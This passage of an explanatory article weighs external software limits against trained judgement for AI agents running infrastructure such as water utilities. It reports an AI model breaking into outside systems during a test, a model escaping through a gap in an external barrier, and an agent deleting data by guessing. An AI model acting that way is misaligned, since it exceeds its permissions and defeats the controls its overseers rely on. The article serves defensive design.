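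The duties may not cover every system that could do damage. The Act describes a safety component as something that protects people or infrastructure but isn't necessary for the supply to function, and it gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An AI that monitored the utility for dangerous pressure would probably count, but the agent that runs the pumps might not, because the supply depends on it.

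### Limits outside the model or better judgement inside it?

People can't be relied on to catch fast errors, so other safeguards are needed. In an August 2026 article for the technology news site GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued for limits that developers set in advance and enforce with software the model doesn't control. He compares them to circuit breakers, which cut the current whatever caused the surge. The model can do a job in any way that stays within those limits.

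Etzioni's main argument against relying on training is that a model that behaves properly in 99.9% of tasks, and carries out several million tasks a day, will misbehave thousands of times a day. Another argument comes from a test in which Claude broke into outside systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access and acted on that belief, but it could in fact reach the internet. Cutting the connection would have prevented the break-ins whatever the model believed.

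Etzioni rejects the objection that AI acts too quickly for anyone to control, arguing that a boundary doesn't need a person if it "holds at machine speed", as the automatic circuit breakers in stock markets do. This is convincing for the fastest harms. A token limited to managing web domains would have blocked the PocketOS deletion in far less than nine seconds.

But people also make mistakes when they set limits. The model that OpenAI stopped by hand in September had escaped through a gap in an external barrier, and the engineer in the AWS outage had broader permissions than expected. The arithmetic about 99.9% applies to barriers too. Limits also have drawbacks, as Etzioni acknowledges. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its test agents internet access because it couldn't otherwise measure what they could do.

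The alternative is to train models to recognise when they are unsure and to stop. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions about ambiguous tasks, and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. THE Journal reported that in September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. ASD's ACSC and its partners want the system's settings to make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

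An agent's trained judgement can handle cases that fixed limits don't cover. An agent with permission to delete old records might notice that "the old ones" could mean two different sets, and ask which one to delete. But an agent that is confident in a wrong answer won't ask, and the PocketOS agent guessed instead of asking.

| Route | Limits outside the model | A model trained to stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
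| Stolen credentials | Restrict what a thief can do with the key | No help if the thief's commands bypass the model; some help against prompt injection |
| Bad update | Block forbidden actions, unless the update also changes the limits | Little help if the update replaces or poisons the model, or crashes the software around it |
| Misread instruction | Stop actions outside the limits, but not a wrong choice within them | Helps if the model notices that something is unclear |
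| Excess permissions | Remove the surplus, if someone sets the limits correctly | May leave a dangerous permission unused, but it remains available |
| Escalation loop | Cap the size or speed of each response | Little help unless the model can see that another system is reacting to it |

External limits cover more of the five routes than training does, and only they work when an attacker has stolen credentials. They deserve priority for any agent with access to physical equipment. Training helps most when instructions are unclear, which is where external limits are weakest.

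The two approaches can be combined. OpenAI uses training, monitoring and security measures that restrict what its models can reach. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models need. If a model broke its rules in one task in a thousand and outside limits blocked 95% of those actions, a million tasks would produce 50 unblocked violations instead of 1,000. This assumes that the limits work as well on the model's worst mistakes as on its ordinary ones, but two safeguards can miss the same things, as the case of Anthropic's testers shows.

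An agent can also make a confident mistake within its limits. Suppose the utility lets its agent set the pressure anywhere from 3 to 8 bar, but one district has old pipes that can take only 5. An agent that chooses 7 bar there breaks no rule and has no reason to ask a person first. A mechanical relief valve set to open at 5 bar could protect the pipes without any software, but only if someone who knows about the old pipes has it fitted before the agent takes over.
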